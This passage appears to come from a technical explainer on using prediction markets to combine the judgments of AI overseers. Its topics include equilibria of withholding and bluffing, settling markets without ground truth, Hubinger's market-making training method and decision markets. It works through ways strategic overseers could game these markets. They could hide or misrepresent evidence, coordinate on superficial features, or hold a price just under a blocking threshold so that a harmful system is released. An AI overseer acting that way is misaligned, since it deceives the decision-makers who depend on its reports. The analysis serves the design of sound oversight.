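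If Alice does nothing on her first turn, Bob moves the price to 0.5 when he has found the feature and to 0 when he hasn't. A price of 0 is already right, so Alice can't earn anything from it. But when Bob moves the price to 0.5, Alice knows whether the program is faulty and can move the price to 1 or 0, earning 69.3 either way. This happens half the time, so Alice waits and earns 34.7 on average.

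Alice trades early instead of holding back when she and Bob give second opinions on the same material. Suppose a program has an even chance of being faulty and both reviewers read all of it. Each reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If Alice trades first and thinks there is a fault, she moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8. That earns 47.0 if she is right and loses 91.6 if she is wrong, for an average of 19.3. If Bob trades first, she will either agree with him and move the price a little further (for example, from 0.8 to 0.94) or disagree and move it back to 0.5. Trading second earns her only 12.6 on average.

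| Evidence | Going first | Going second | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part each | 21.6 | 34.7 | 56.2 |
| Second opinions | 19.3 | 12.6 | 31.9 |

The same reasoning explains both choices. Alice trades last, and by then she has worked out Bob's signal from his trade, so the final forecast is the pooled answer whatever she did at the start. Their total expected earnings are therefore fixed, and Alice gets whatever Bob doesn't. Bob's expected earnings are the value his signal adds to what Alice has already revealed. She should therefore reveal her evidence at the start if that makes his signal less valuable, and hide it if revealing it would make his signal more valuable.

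*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives the exact formula for that value. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who reveals a signal X after a history of trades H expects to earn b times I(X; W | H). The term I(X; W | H) is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which X reduces uncertainty about the answer W for someone who has already seen H. All the figures in the table come from this formula.

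Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, brought together two separate projects on this question, one of them by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami. They distinguish two ways in which signals can be related:

- Signals are conditionally independent if, for someone who knows the answer, one trader's signal gives no clue to another's. Second opinions with independent mistakes are like this. Honest trading at the earliest turn is then the only equilibrium, for any finite number of traders and trades.
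- Signals are independent if one gives no clue to another for someone who doesn't know the answer. The contents of two separately written parts are like this. If any trader has more than one turn, honest trading at the earliest turn is not an equilibrium.

That left open what traders with independent signals would do instead. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, found every equilibrium of the finite game and showed that the traders withhold their information as long as they can. If a rival's last turn comes before a trader's own, the trader reveals nothing until the rival has taken it. If three reviewers trade in the order A, B, C, A, B, C, then B reveals nothing before the fifth trade and C nothing before the sixth. Only A, whose last turn comes before the others', may reveal its evidence on its first turn.

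These proofs assume that every signal changes the forecast, whatever the other traders have seen. The two-part program violates this assumption, because Alice's signal doesn't change the forecast once Bob has failed to find the feature. A direct calculation still shows that waiting is an equilibrium in this case, and that no plan earns Alice more than 34.7 in any equilibrium.

### Substitutes and complements

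Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner generalised these results in *Informational Substitutes* to any signals and any strictly proper scoring rule. Let V(A) be the expected score of someone who knows signal A and reports honestly, and V(∅) the expected score of someone with no signal. Two signals are substitutes if

V(A, B) − V(A) ≤ V(B) − V(∅),

so that B adds less for someone who already has A. They are complements if the inequality goes the other way. This is how economists treat ordinary goods, where a second umbrella is worth less than the first but a left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one.

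A trader can reveal part of what it knows, so comparing whole signals isn't enough. Suppose Alice and Bob have both seen the same test fail, and each has also read a different part of the program. Alice should trade on the test before Bob does and hold back what she read. Chen and Waggoner therefore define three strengths of each property. Signals are weak substitutes if the value of B falls as somebody learns more whole signals. They are moderate substitutes if it also falls when somebody goes from knowing a fact about a signal (such as whether a number is even) to knowing all of it. They are strong substitutes if this holds for randomised hints too, such as a report that is true 70% of the time. Complements have the same three strengths. The market results require the strong versions in a strict form, where the value actually changes. Traders must also be able to recognise each other's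 signals from honest trades.

With strong substitutes, all traders rush in every equilibrium, meaning that each one reports honestly before the next newcomer's first turn. This holds for any set of traders and any trading order. With strong complements, all traders delay as long as possible in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium (one that doesn't rely on threats nobody would carry out), as Gao and colleagues found for independent signals.

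Both results have converses. If the signals are not strong substitutes, then for some order of trading, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium has everyone rushing. If they are not strong complements, then for some set of traders and some order, no such equilibrium has everyone delaying. So neither guarantee extends beyond its definition, although a particular market outside these definitions may still turn out well.

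Under the logarithmic rule, conditionally independent signals are strong substitutes, so overseers giving second opinions will trade promptly. But a decision-maker who knows how reliable the overseers are has little need for a market here, because they can combine the verdicts directly. Two independent verdicts of "fault", each right 80% of the time, raise the odds of a fault from 1:1 to 4:1 and then to 16:1, a probability of 0.94, which the market also reaches. Unconditionally independent signals are complements, and with these the average of the overseers' opinions can be badly wrong while a market can reach the right answer. Strategic overseers will therefore hold back in the cases where a market would help most.

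Real overseers often fall between the two. Their mistakes are correlated, but correlation alone doesn't determine which way they will behave. Two copies of a model that make the same mistakes on the same code are close to perfect substitutes, since the second copy adds nothing. But suppose Alice's evidence comes from a testing tool that is right 80% of the time, and Bob knows only whether the tool worked properly on this run. At even odds and b = 100, Bob's knowledge is worth nothing on its own. After Alice reveals her result, it is worth 50.0, more than twice the 19.3 she earned by going first. An overseer who checks another overseer's methods will often have complementary evidence like Bob's.

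Anunrojwong and colleagues study the cases in between, where Alice might do best by giving a hint. They first suppose that she can commit to a disclosure plan, which fixes what she will reveal for each thing she might have seen, and that Bob knows the plan. Choosing the plan is then a problem in Bayesian persuasion, the theory of how an informed person should choose what to disclose to influence someone else's action. They prove that the best plan with commitment is also an equilibrium, up to a negligible error, of the ordinary market, where Alice can't commit.

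This makes some markets solvable by computer. Anunrojwong and colleagues give an efficient method for approximating Alice's best plan as closely as desired when the scoring rule is smooth and Alice has a small, fixed number of possible signals. Another method works when Bob's possible signals and the possible answers are both few. The general case remains open. An overseer that has read a large codebase could have seen any of an enormous number of signals, so nobody can yet compute what a perfectly strategic overseer would do, and the overseer itself may not be able to either.

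### Bluffing

Alice could also trade against her own evidence. Suppose she has not found the feature in part A, so she knows that the program is sound, but she buys until the price is 0.5, as if she had found it. She loses 40.5 on this trade, when an honest trade to 0 would have earned 28.8, so the bluff costs her 69.3. If Bob has found the feature and believes her, he will push the price almost to 1. With a ceiling of 0.99995, as in Galanis's benchmark, Alice can then push it back to the bottom for a profit of 990, while Bob loses 921. Bob finds the feature half the time, so if he always trusted Alice, she would expect to make 495 from a bluff that costs 69.3, and she would have reason to lie.

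Chen and colleagues work out how much Bob should trust Alice in an equivalent game with coin flips, where Alice must either trade honestly or trade as if she had seen heads. In the program example, Alice bluffs one time in three when she has found nothing. Bob allows for this, so when he has found the feature himself, he moves the price only to 0.75. Alice can then earn 138.6 by correcting him. She gets this chance half the time, so her expected gain is 69.3, which exactly offsets her loss from bluffing.

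In this equilibrium Alice earns 28.8 on average. She would earn 21.6 if she always revealed what she knows and Bob knew she was honest, and 34.7 if she stayed silent until her last turn. So she would rather stay silent if she can. Bluffing matters more in markets where overseers must trade every round, or where they misjudge how honest the others are.

With second opinions, bluffing loses money. If Alice thinks there is a fault and moves the price to 0.2 instead of 0.8, she expects to lose 63.9 on that trade and recover 56.0 when she corrects Bob, a net loss of 7.9. She would have earned 19.3 by trading honestly.

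### When delay becomes loss

Delay alone need not make the final price less accurate. In every equilibrium of a finite market, each trader reports honestly on its last turn, because it has no later trades whose profit an honest report could reduce. In the example of the two-part program, if Alice waits, the closing price is still 1 for a faulty program and 0 for a sound one. The decision-maker pays the same subsidy but gets the answer later.

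The evidence is lost if Alice misses her last turn, perhaps because the market closes early or the computer running her fails. The price for a faulty program then closes at 0.5 instead of 1. A fixed closing time can also cause evidence to be lost when nobody has assigned the turns. Chen and colleagues studied traders who each trade once, with one of them choosing the order. When the signals are independent, that trader chooses to go second, whatever it has seen. If both reviewers of the two-part program wait until the final second and trade without seeing each other's price, each one aims for 0.5 when it has found the feature, and no trader is left to infer that the program must be faulty.

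Removing the closing time doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues proved that if the signals are independent and the market can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals everything in a finite number of trades. If one did, the last two traders to reveal something would have to be honest, but the earlier of them would do better to bluff and trade again later. The price of a separable security still gets closer to the pooled answer, but a decision-maker who stops the market on a particular day can't tell from the price how close it is.

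### False consensus

A price can stop moving, as if the traders agreed, before it reflects what they know together. In the program with mismatched units, the price stays at 0.5 even though the reviewers together know the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus and prove it can't happen when the traders' signals are conditionally independent.

The result also covers approximate agreement. If none of n traders could expect to earn more than ε from one more honest trade, everything they haven't revealed is worth at most nε in total. Suppose five overseers have given second opinions and none could expect to earn more than 1 from another trade. Their unrevealed evidence is then worth at most 5, compared with 69.3 for settling a yes-or-no question at even odds. The bound holds even if the overseers have traded only on hints or rough summaries of what they know.

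The proof relies on the fact that conditionally independent signals are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If each remaining signal is nearly worthless, all of them together are too. Independent signals, however, are worth at least the sum of their separate values. For example, each reviewer's evidence about units is worth 0 alone, but the two together are worth 69.3.

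A quiet market is therefore a good sign when the overseers have all judged the same material and their mistakes are independent. When they have read different parts, a quiet market may mean that they agree, that they are waiting for each other, or that none of them can express what it knows by trading. The guarantee also doesn't cover overseers that share a blind spot, because their mistakes are not independent.

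### One turn each, discounts and early closing

The simplest remedy is to let each overseer trade once, in an order the decision-maker sets. Anunrojwong and colleagues note that honesty is then the best choice whatever the other traders do. Wagering mechanisms also avoid repeated trading, by having everyone submit a single report.

But limiting each trader to one turn can also lose information. In the version of the units problem where part B is metric with probability 0.51, reviewer B has no reason to move the price until A has traded. If B goes first and gets no second turn, the market closes at 0.49 or 0.51. The rule is also easy to evade if one operator controls several overseers, since a copy of Alice can take the second turn that Alice isn't allowed.

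A developer could instead train each overseer only on the profit from its current trade. An overseer that cared only about that profit would have no reason to wait, but training might not produce such an overseer.

Chen and colleagues propose paying less for later trades. Their discounted LMSR multiplies the payment for the i-th trade by δ^(i−1), where δ is between 0 and 1. They prove that when two traders with independent signals take turns, the price converges to the pooled answer at an exponential rate in every equilibrium. The proof does not cover the case where neither signal is informative on its own.

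The two-part program shows how the proof works. Suppose payments halve after each round, in which Alice and Bob take one turn each. In equilibrium each must expect at least 21.6, the value of going first, so together they must expect at least 43.2. All their evidence is worth 56.2. If evidence worth D is still hidden after the first round, they have collected 56.2 − D and can collect at most D/2 later. The sum can reach 43.2 only if D is no more than about 26. So they must reveal evidence worth at least half the total in the first round, and the same argument applies to what remains.

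Discounting also makes bluffing rarer. In the coin-flip game, halving the payment for Alice's last trade cuts her bluffing from one time in three to one in fifteen. Eliminating it takes a much larger discount, because correcting a price near 1 can be so profitable. If Bob trusted Alice completely and the price could go as high as 0.99995, the decision-maker would have to cut her last payment to 14% of its normal value before honesty paid better. Capping the price at 0.99 raises that figure to about 30% but makes the price less precise.

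*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It describes three mechanisms for getting forward-looking forecasters to report truthfully and promptly, and finds that a discounted market scoring rule meets all the requirements in almost all prediction settings. But an overseer that needs an hour to run its tests would earn less than one that skimmed the code, so heavy discounts could leave the decision-maker with prompt trades based on shallow evidence.

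Closing the market at a random time gives traders a similar reason to hurry. A risk-neutral trader treats a 50% chance of losing its next turn like a 50% cut in the payment for that turn. In the two-part program, Alice prefers to reveal everything immediately if the chance of losing her last turn is above 38%. But if she waits and the market closes before that turn, the decision-maker never gets her evidence, whereas under a discount she would still have revealed it for a smaller payment. Discounting therefore seems better unless the decision-maker needs an early answer.

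Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, set a higher standard. They want prompt honesty to be each trader's best choice even when the others are manipulating the market, and they don't assume a common prior. They show that an ordinary scoring-rule market meets this standard only under three conditions:

- The traders report in an order fixed in advance.
- Each trader reports once and has no other way to influence the rest.
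- No trader expects to lose by taking account of what others believe.

The second condition would be hard to enforce among AI systems that can exchange messages outside the market. Ghoneim and Williamson design payment rules that need none of the three conditions. These rules increase the decision-maker's worst-case loss, and Ghoneim and Williamson show that no smaller increase would be enough.

### Changing the scoring rule

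Whether signals are substitutes depends partly on the scoring rule, so a decision-maker might choose a rule that makes traders hurry. Suppose 90% of programs are sound and two reviewers are each independently right 80% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, going first is worth 7.3 and going second 5.9. Under the quadratic rule (the Brier score turned into a reward, also multiplied by 100), going first is worth 3.0 and going second 3.8. One bad verdict lowers the chance that the program is sound from 0.90 to 0.69, but two lower it to 0.36, and the quadratic rule puts relatively more weight on that second step. Chen and Waggoner use this example to show that conditionally independent signals are not always substitutes under the quadratic rule. The logarithmic rule is the safer choice when overseers are looking for rare faults.

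A different rule can also make going first worth more than going second in the two-part program. Suppose reviewers can only buy a contract that costs 75 and pays 100 if the program is sound. A reviewer that finds its own part free of the feature knows that the program is sound, so it buys and makes 25, while one that finds the feature doesn't buy. If each trade is paid according to how much it improves the result under this rule, going first earns 12.5 on average and going second earns 6.25. This crude rule gives reviewers no reason to report exact probabilities, though *Informational Substitutes* notes that a slight change would fix that. The comparison also leaves out partial hints, so it doesn't prove that Alice would reveal everything.

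Chen and Waggoner generally advise rewarding movements near the opening forecast more than movements far from it. But they also prove that no scoring rule can work for some signals, and the mismatched units are an example. At even odds, learning the units of one part doesn't change the forecast, and no proper scoring rule rewards an unchanged forecast, so the reviewer that completes the pair gets the whole reward. The signals remain complements under every scoring rule if each part is metric with the same probability, anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. In such cases the decision-maker has to change who sees what, so that nobody has to wait for the missing half.

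## Theory: how to settle a market when nobody can check the answer

A prediction market on an election can pay its traders because officials eventually announce a winner, but a market of overseers may have no equivalent announcement. A decision-maker who could easily check whether a program has a fault would hardly need overseers, so the questions for which a market would be most useful are often the hardest to settle. An expert might need a week to find the answer, or nobody might be able to find it.

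The decision-maker can still establish the truth for a few questions and pay only on those, pay according to what a person later concludes, or pay each trader according to what other traders forecast.

### Checking a few questions at random

Suppose an expert has time to check 5% of programs. The decision-maker runs a market on every program and, once trading has closed, draws the 5% at random. Traders get 20 times the normal payment on these programs and nothing on the rest. A trade that would have earned x now has a 5% chance of earning 20x, which is still x on average. This holds for every possible trade, so a risk-neutral trader behaves exactly as it would if the expert checked everything. (It also withholds and bluffs just as much.)

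The payments become far more erratic, however. If a trade's payment has mean m and variance v when the expert checks everything, then checking only a share q of the questions leaves the mean at m but raises the variance to

v/q + m²(1 − q)/q,

which is 20v + 19m² at 5%. When reviewer A finds the feature in the two-part program, it has an even chance of gaining 69.3 or losing 40.5, with a mean of 14.4 and a standard deviation of 55. With random checks it gets nothing 95% of the time, and otherwise gains 1,386 or loses 811. The mean is still 14.4, but the standard deviation is 254.

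A trader that dislikes risk will therefore trade less. So will one with little money, because reviewer A now has to put up 811 to move the price from 0.25 to 0.50. With only 500, it could move the price no further than 0.42. If the payments serve as training rewards, the developer needs about 21 times as many questions to estimate a trade's average reward as precisely.

The market maker's largest loss on a yes-or-no question at b = 100 rises from 69.3 to 1,386, but only on the questions that the expert checks. If the decision-maker draws exactly 50 questions out of 1,000, the largest possible total loss is 69,315, the same as for 1,000 ordinary markets. Making a separate 5% draw for each question is riskier because the number of checks varies. In the extremely unlikely case that the expert checks every question, the total loss could reach 1.4 million.

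The market would still reward honesty without the multiplier, because a proper scoring rule rewards the truth even if a report has only a small chance of being scored, as Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. But a market with b = 100 would then pay like one with b = 5. Reviewer A's expected earnings from trading first would fall from 21.6 to 1.1, which might be too little to justify reading the code.

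The check rate can also vary between questions, as long as each question's multiplier is one divided by its check rate. A decision-maker could check half of the programs with a worrying price and 1% of the others. The largest loss on a program in the second group would be 6,931.

*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) describes a similar scheme, the "audit lottery", for markets too small to pay a judge. In Hanson's example, a market holds $10 and can spend up to 10% of that on judging, but the judge charges $5. The organisers gamble the $10 for a chance at $50. If they win, every contract gains value and the market can pay the judge. If they lose, the contracts are worthless and no verdict is needed. Traders who dislike the extra risk can offset it by betting on the other side of the lottery.

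Random checks work less well for rare events. If 10 programs in 10,000 contain sabotage and the expert checks 500 at random, there is a 60% chance that none of the 10 is among them. The incentives survive in theory, but an overseer that learns from its past payments would have almost nothing to learn from. And the whole scheme assumes that the expert gets the right answer after enough work. (A separate problem arises when the decision-maker's own intervention prevents a question from ever having an answer.)

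### Paying according to a person's later judgment

When no check is conclusive, the decision-maker can settle the market on a person's considered opinion. The traders then forecast that opinion rather than the truth. How much this matters depends on whether they can predict the person's mistakes.

Suppose human reviewers catch 70% of faults and never raise a false alarm. If nobody can tell which faults they will miss, a program that the overseers know to be faulty trades at 0.70 and a sound one at 0, so the decision-maker can still tell them apart. But if the overseers know that people miss a certain subtle kind of fault, a program with that fault also trades at 0. Better-informed traders therefore make the price predict the reviewers' verdict more accurately, even though it becomes less useful for detecting faults in these programs.

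Hanson suggests using part of the judges' fee to buy them contracts that pay out if an independent group, judging much later or with a larger budget, upholds their verdict. This gives judges a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help with mistakes that the second group would also make.

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, made human judgment the basis of a training method in 2020. *AI safety via market making* uses two models, M and Adv, and a human. For a yes-or-no question, each round of training goes as follows:

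1. M predicts the probability that the human will give to "yes" at the end of the process.
2. Adv, which can consult M, writes a piece of text intended to change that prediction as much as possible.
3. M reads the text and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until M's predictions stop changing.
4. The human reads everything Adv has written and gives a final probability.

Training pushes each of M's predictions towards the human's final probability and rewards Adv for the size of the change each piece of text causes. After training, the developer discards Adv and asks M alone.

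In the two-part program, M might start by predicting that the human will put the chance of a fault at 0.25. Adv points out that part A relies on part B to check the input, and M moves to 0.50. Adv then points out that part B relies on part A, and M moves close to 1. Nothing else Adv could write changes the prediction, and the human agrees with it after reading both points. With enough training, M should give this final prediction immediately, because it has learned to anticipate everything Adv could bring up.

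The comparison with a market comes from a thought experiment about a trader who can influence the event they bet on. The trader profits by moving the event's probability as far as possible from the market price. If the price remains stable while the trader is active, it already reflects everything the trader could do. Here the event is the human's opinion and the trader's actions are arguments, so a stable prediction should match what the human would think after hearing every argument that matters.

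Hubinger claims several advantages over debate. A debate covers only the best arguments for two positions, while Adv can raise anything that would change the human's mind. Adv can also question and inspect the version of itself that wrote an earlier piece of text. If that text contained a lie, Adv would earn a reward for exposing it, because that would move M's prediction back.

Another claimed advantage is that both models can be myopic at every step. If Adv planned ahead, it could release its evidence in small pieces to collect more reward, much as Alice withholds hers. Hubinger would use M to help look for such planning during training. He expects detecting whether a model plans ahead at all to be easier than measuring how far ahead it plans. Debate needs the second kind of test, because a debater has to plan within a debate but shouldn't plan beyond it.

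### How hard a question can the human settle?

In the discussion below the proposal, a reader objected that market making could answer only easier questions than debate. The objection uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In an idealised debate, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, because the judge only has to decide which debater is right about one small point of disagreement. In market making, the human has to reach the answer from the text alone, which limits the method to NP, the class of problems with a short proof that the human can check. Most computer scientists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

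The reader's example is adding up a list of numbers when each argument can include only two numbers and their sum. Debaters can settle a dispute over 1,024 numbers in about 10 steps by repeatedly picking the half of the list they disagree about. Adv would need about 1,000 arguments, because the human has no reason to trust an unproved claim about half the list.

Hubinger replied that Adv could cite M's own predictions. Suppose the human accepts only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, Adv can argue that the sum is that number. For a longer list, Adv can argue that M predicts x for the first half and y for the second, so the total is x + y. If M gets a one-number list wrong, Adv can correct it and earn a reward. Once M is right about every shorter list, the only argument available about a longer one gives the correct total, so M has to predict that total too. By induction, a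 fully trained M is right about lists of any length, and the human never needs more than one argument. Hubinger extended this reasoning to the class R, which contains every problem that some computer program can always decide.

The argument applies to M after training has perfected it. The reader pointed out that the human would have to trust M's answers during training, when many of them are wrong. M could then support "8 − 5 = 2" with its answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and support that with its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Arithmetic avoids such circles because a long list always breaks down into shorter ones. It is much less clear what the simpler parts of "is this program safe to release?" would be. Hubinger agreed that this needed experiments.

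The reader also doubted that training would ever reach the perfect M, because Adv earns nothing once M is always right. Suppose the human must count the heads among many coins, can look at only one coin at a time, and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. If Adv reveals random coins one by one, each changes the human's estimate by half a head, and Adv collects a reward every time. Hubinger answered that Adv would not be myopic in his sense if it chose this policy for its effect on M's earlier predictions. He admitted that it was still unknown whether developers could reliably train that kind of myopia.

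### A persuasive falsehood

The most damaging objection for oversight is that a person may stop changing their mind while still wrong. Suppose Adv produces a neat but mistaken proof that a program is safe, and the human lacks the expertise to understand the flaw. Adv earns a reward for pointing out the flaw only if that would change the human's final opinion. If it wouldn't, M settles on "safe". Another reader suggested that Adv's first message might persuade the human to ignore everything that followed.

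Hubinger concedes much of this in his reply. He hopes cross-examination will expose false arguments, but accepts that some may convince people more than any true argument does, even after people have heard all the counterarguments. He thinks market making probably handles this problem better than debate because it isn't limited to two sides, but he doesn't hold that view very strongly.

Some questions would also take people far longer to settle than any training example would. One reader asked what M would have told an educated person in 1690 who wanted to know whether liberal democracy was a good idea. Hubinger replied that the answer depends on still-unknown facts about how neural networks generalise.

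Market making could still suit questions where people can recognise a good argument, such as an input that makes a program crash. *From Competition to Coordination*, a later proposal, tested a version with language models.

### Paying according to a better-informed trader

The remaining option needs no outside judge. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, settle a market on its own last forecast. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and each make one. After every forecast the market closes with probability α. If the last trader gives probability r to a fault, a trader that moved the forecast from p to p′ receives

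b [r ln(p′/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))].

This is the LMSR payment averaged over the last trader's beliefs, which is why Srinivasan and colleagues call it a cross-entropy rule. Cross-entropy measures how badly one forecast fits another. A contract on a fault pays r, the last forecast, instead of 1 or 0. If the last forecast is 0.94, a trader that moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 38.7. In an ordinary market, the same trade would earn 47.0 if the program proved faulty.

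The last k traders get a flat fee, because the final forecast comes too soon after theirs. The danger is that a trader may mislead the trader whose forecast will determine its pay. Suppose 10% of programs are faulty and each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time. The first reviewer finds no fault, so its honest forecast is 0.027. It could pretend to have found one and forecast 0.308. Its expected payment depends on how many honest reviewers follow and add evidence of their own:

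| Reviewers who follow | Honest forecast | Pretended fault |
|---|---|---|
| None (the first forecast stands) | 4.0 | 16.4 |
| One | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Two | 4.0 | −3.4 |

The first reviewer can earn a large reward by making a false claim about the program if nobody else looks at it, because a surprising forecast that others accept earns more than an unsurprising one. As later reviewers add evidence, the final forecast depends less on the first reviewer's claim and more on the truth. With enough later reviewers, the final forecast becomes a good substitute for the true answer.

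Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting by everyone is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which any lie would lower the liar's expected payment, if

k > ln[L(e^L − e^(−L)) / (8(τη(1 − η))²)] / (−ln(1 − δ)), where L = ln((1 − η)/η).

Here η is the smallest probability of any signal, given the answer. The overlap between the signals a trader gets from faulty and from sound programs is at most 1 − δ, and τ measures how different a trader's two most similar signals are. The formula gives k = 6 for reviewers that are right 60%, 80% or 90% of the time. This value of k guarantees honesty whatever the forecast was beforehand, so a particular market may need a smaller one.

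The decision-maker would set α to 1/16 to have an average of ten traders paid on their forecasts in addition to these six. The closing time has to be random because a trader that knew it was among the last six would have no reason to work.

The theorem assumes that traders are rational and risk-neutral and share a common prior. It also assumes that their signals are conditionally independent, that different signals always lead to different forecasts, and that no signal is conclusive or nearly worthless. Second opinions on the same code can meet these conditions. The two-part program doesn't, because its reviewers see different parts and a reviewer that doesn't find the feature has conclusive evidence that there is no fault. So the theorem doesn't cover the kind of evidence for which a market helps most.

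### When the traders share a blind spot

Overseers that share a blind spot violate conditional independence, and a self-resolving market then rewards them for missing the same faults. Suppose a program has a fault that only one overseer can recognise. A market on whether the program is faulty opens at 0.25. The first overseer misses the fault and moves the price to 0.05. The second finds it and moves the price to 0.95. The third misses it, takes the second overseer's trade for a mistake, and moves the price back to 0.05, where it stays until the market closes.

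| Overseer | Price move | Paid on the last forecast | Paid on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, misses the fault | 0.25 to 0.05 | +14.4 | −160.9 |
| Second, finds the fault | 0.05 to 0.95 | −265.0 | +294.4 |
| Third, misses the fault | 0.95 to 0.05 | +265.0 | −294.4 |

The second overseer would have done better to stay silent and earn nothing. If these payments were used as training rewards, they would train it to stop reporting what the other overseers can't see.

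Srinivasan and colleagues also show that the market has uninformative equilibria, in which every trader gives the same forecast regardless of its evidence. If each trader expects the others to say 0.02, none gains by saying anything different. In these equilibria, all traders except the first earn zero on their forecasts, so they would prefer the honest equilibrium if looking at the evidence cost nothing.

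But reading code takes effort. In the earlier example of second opinions at even odds, the first reviewer expects to earn 19.3 from honest work, the second 12.6 and the fifth only 5.1. If reading the code takes effort worth 6 in the same units, the fifth reviewer would on average do better to repeat the current price. So would every later reviewer, and the last forecast would then contain no more evidence than the fourth. The early reviewers would also have less reason to be honest, because their incentives depend on later reviewers adding evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the problem of effort for future work, but note that a decision-maker with k trusted agents could put them at the end, which would restore the incentives if those agents actually examine the program.

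### What happens when people and models are paid for agreement

Peer prediction pays people by comparing their reports with other people's. The simplest version pays for matching answers, which encourages people to guess the majority opinion. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture is better off writing just "lynx". More elaborate versions make honest reporting an equilibrium, but uninformative equilibria remain.

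Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain why these equilibria are hard to remove. Students who grade each other's essays can see the length and the spelling mistakes at a glance. If they all grade on that basis, they agree perfectly without reading the essays. A scheme that uses only the grades, with no prior information about how honest grades would be distributed, can't distinguish this agreement from honest agreement. AI overseers could similarly coordinate on a program's length or coding style.

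Gao and colleagues prove that, for a large class of schemes, using peer prediction for the unchecked questions increases the number of expert checks needed to make honesty the most attractive equilibrium. It is better to pay according to a trusted report when there is one and a fixed amount otherwise. Honesty is then each trader's best choice whatever the others do, because their actions don't affect that trader's payment. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) rates a peer-prediction scheme by the share of questions that a decision-maker would have to check to do equally well. A rating of 0 means the scheme is no better than paying at random.

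Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for paying people without knowing the truth and found the evidence for them limited and generally weak. In one experiment with a very simple game, people soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and those who received a fixed payment were more truthful. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, which favoured the fixed payment. A later trial is more encouraging for self-resolving markets. Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people make forecasts and paid some of them for predicting what a separate team of proven forecasters would say. Those paid this way were significantly more accurate than people without such an incentive, and about as accurate as people paid on the real outcomes. However, the reference team was better informed, and its members were paid on the real outcomes.

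There is less evidence about language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) gave peer-prediction scores to three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model in 85 subject areas, with a smaller model as the only expert. The larger models scored higher, and scores tended to be higher in subjects where the answers were more accurate. Peer prediction can help tell better answers from worse ones without an answer key, but it faces a harder test when models have information about the scores and adjust their answers to raise them.

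### AI panels as settlers

The decision-maker could also have a separate panel of AI models settle the market. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested this on 1,189 questions that the prediction market Kalshi had already settled. Three models each read the same search results and decided whether the event had happened. A vote weighted by their confidence was right 83.4% of the time, barely better than the best single model (82.4%), because the models often made the same mistakes. When they read each other's reasoning and voted again, accuracy fell to 76.1%. Kota attributes the drop to confidently wrong models persuading the others.

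These were fairly old models, and newer ones would probably do better, but the figures help illustrate how unreliable settlement affects a market. If a panel is wrong 16.6% of the time and nobody can predict when, an overseer that is certain of a fault should move the price only to 0.83. Starting from even odds with b = 100, its expected reward falls from 69.3 to 24.4.

Kota's remedy is to let the panel settle only the questions on which it is unanimous and confident, and to send the rest to people. The panel was unanimous and confident on 47% of the questions, and it was right on 97.9% of those. At that accuracy, the same overseer would expect to earn 59.0. Accuracy ranged from about 93% on sports to 58% on companies, so a rule that works for well-reported events may not work for judging code.

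This remedy can also fail when the panel and the traders share a blind spot. The panel will then be unanimous and confident about the programs that everyone has misjudged, so no person will look at them. A decision-maker who uses such a panel should therefore draw some of the random expert checks from the questions the panel was most certain about.

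## Theory: what changes when the decision-maker acts on the price

The theorems on full revelation assume that acting on the price cannot change what the security pays. That is reasonable for a contract on whether a program has a fault, because the fault is there whether or not anyone releases the program. But a decision-maker may care more about what a system will do once people use it, and may want the forecast to stop dangerous systems. If the decision-maker stops a system, nobody finds out what it would have done.

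Suppose several overseers trade a contract that pays 1 if a new AI system causes harm in its first month of use. The market opens at 0.1, with b = 100. If the closing price is 0.3 or more, the decision-maker blocks the system and cancels all bets. One overseer knows from its evidence that the system will cause harm if released. If it moves the price to 0.29, the decision-maker releases the system, the harm occurs, and the overseer earns 100 ln(0.29/0.1), or about 106. If it moves the price close to 1, the decision-maker blocks the system and the overseer earns nothing. A profit-maximising overseer therefore stops at 0.29, and the decision-maker releases a system that the overseer knew to be harmful.

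Letting the bets stand would be worse. A blocked system causes no harm, so the contract pays 0 and the overseer loses money by giving the warning.

| Closing price | Decision | Profit if the decision-maker cancels bets on blocked systems | Profit if all bets stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | Release | +106 | +106 |
| 0.30 | Block | 0 | −25 |
| 0.99 | Block | 0 | −450 |

An overseer that puts the chance of harm at only 50% also does best by stopping at 0.29, so the price doesn't show whether an overseer is seriously worried or certain. Lowering the threshold doesn't help. If the decision-maker starts blocking at 0.29, overseers will stop at 0.28, and so on down to the opening price, where the decision-maker would block everything.

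Ostrovsky's proof fails here, even though the contract is separable, because it relies on the fact that a better-informed trader can always profit by correcting a wrong price. In this market, that profit disappears at the threshold.

Cancelling bets also lets an overseer raise a false alarm without losing money. Suppose an overseer has moved the price to 0.29 and then learns that the system is safe. It will lose 24 if the release goes ahead. If it has the last trade, it can push the price to 0.3 to stop the release and get its money back.

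### Regulators who learn from prices

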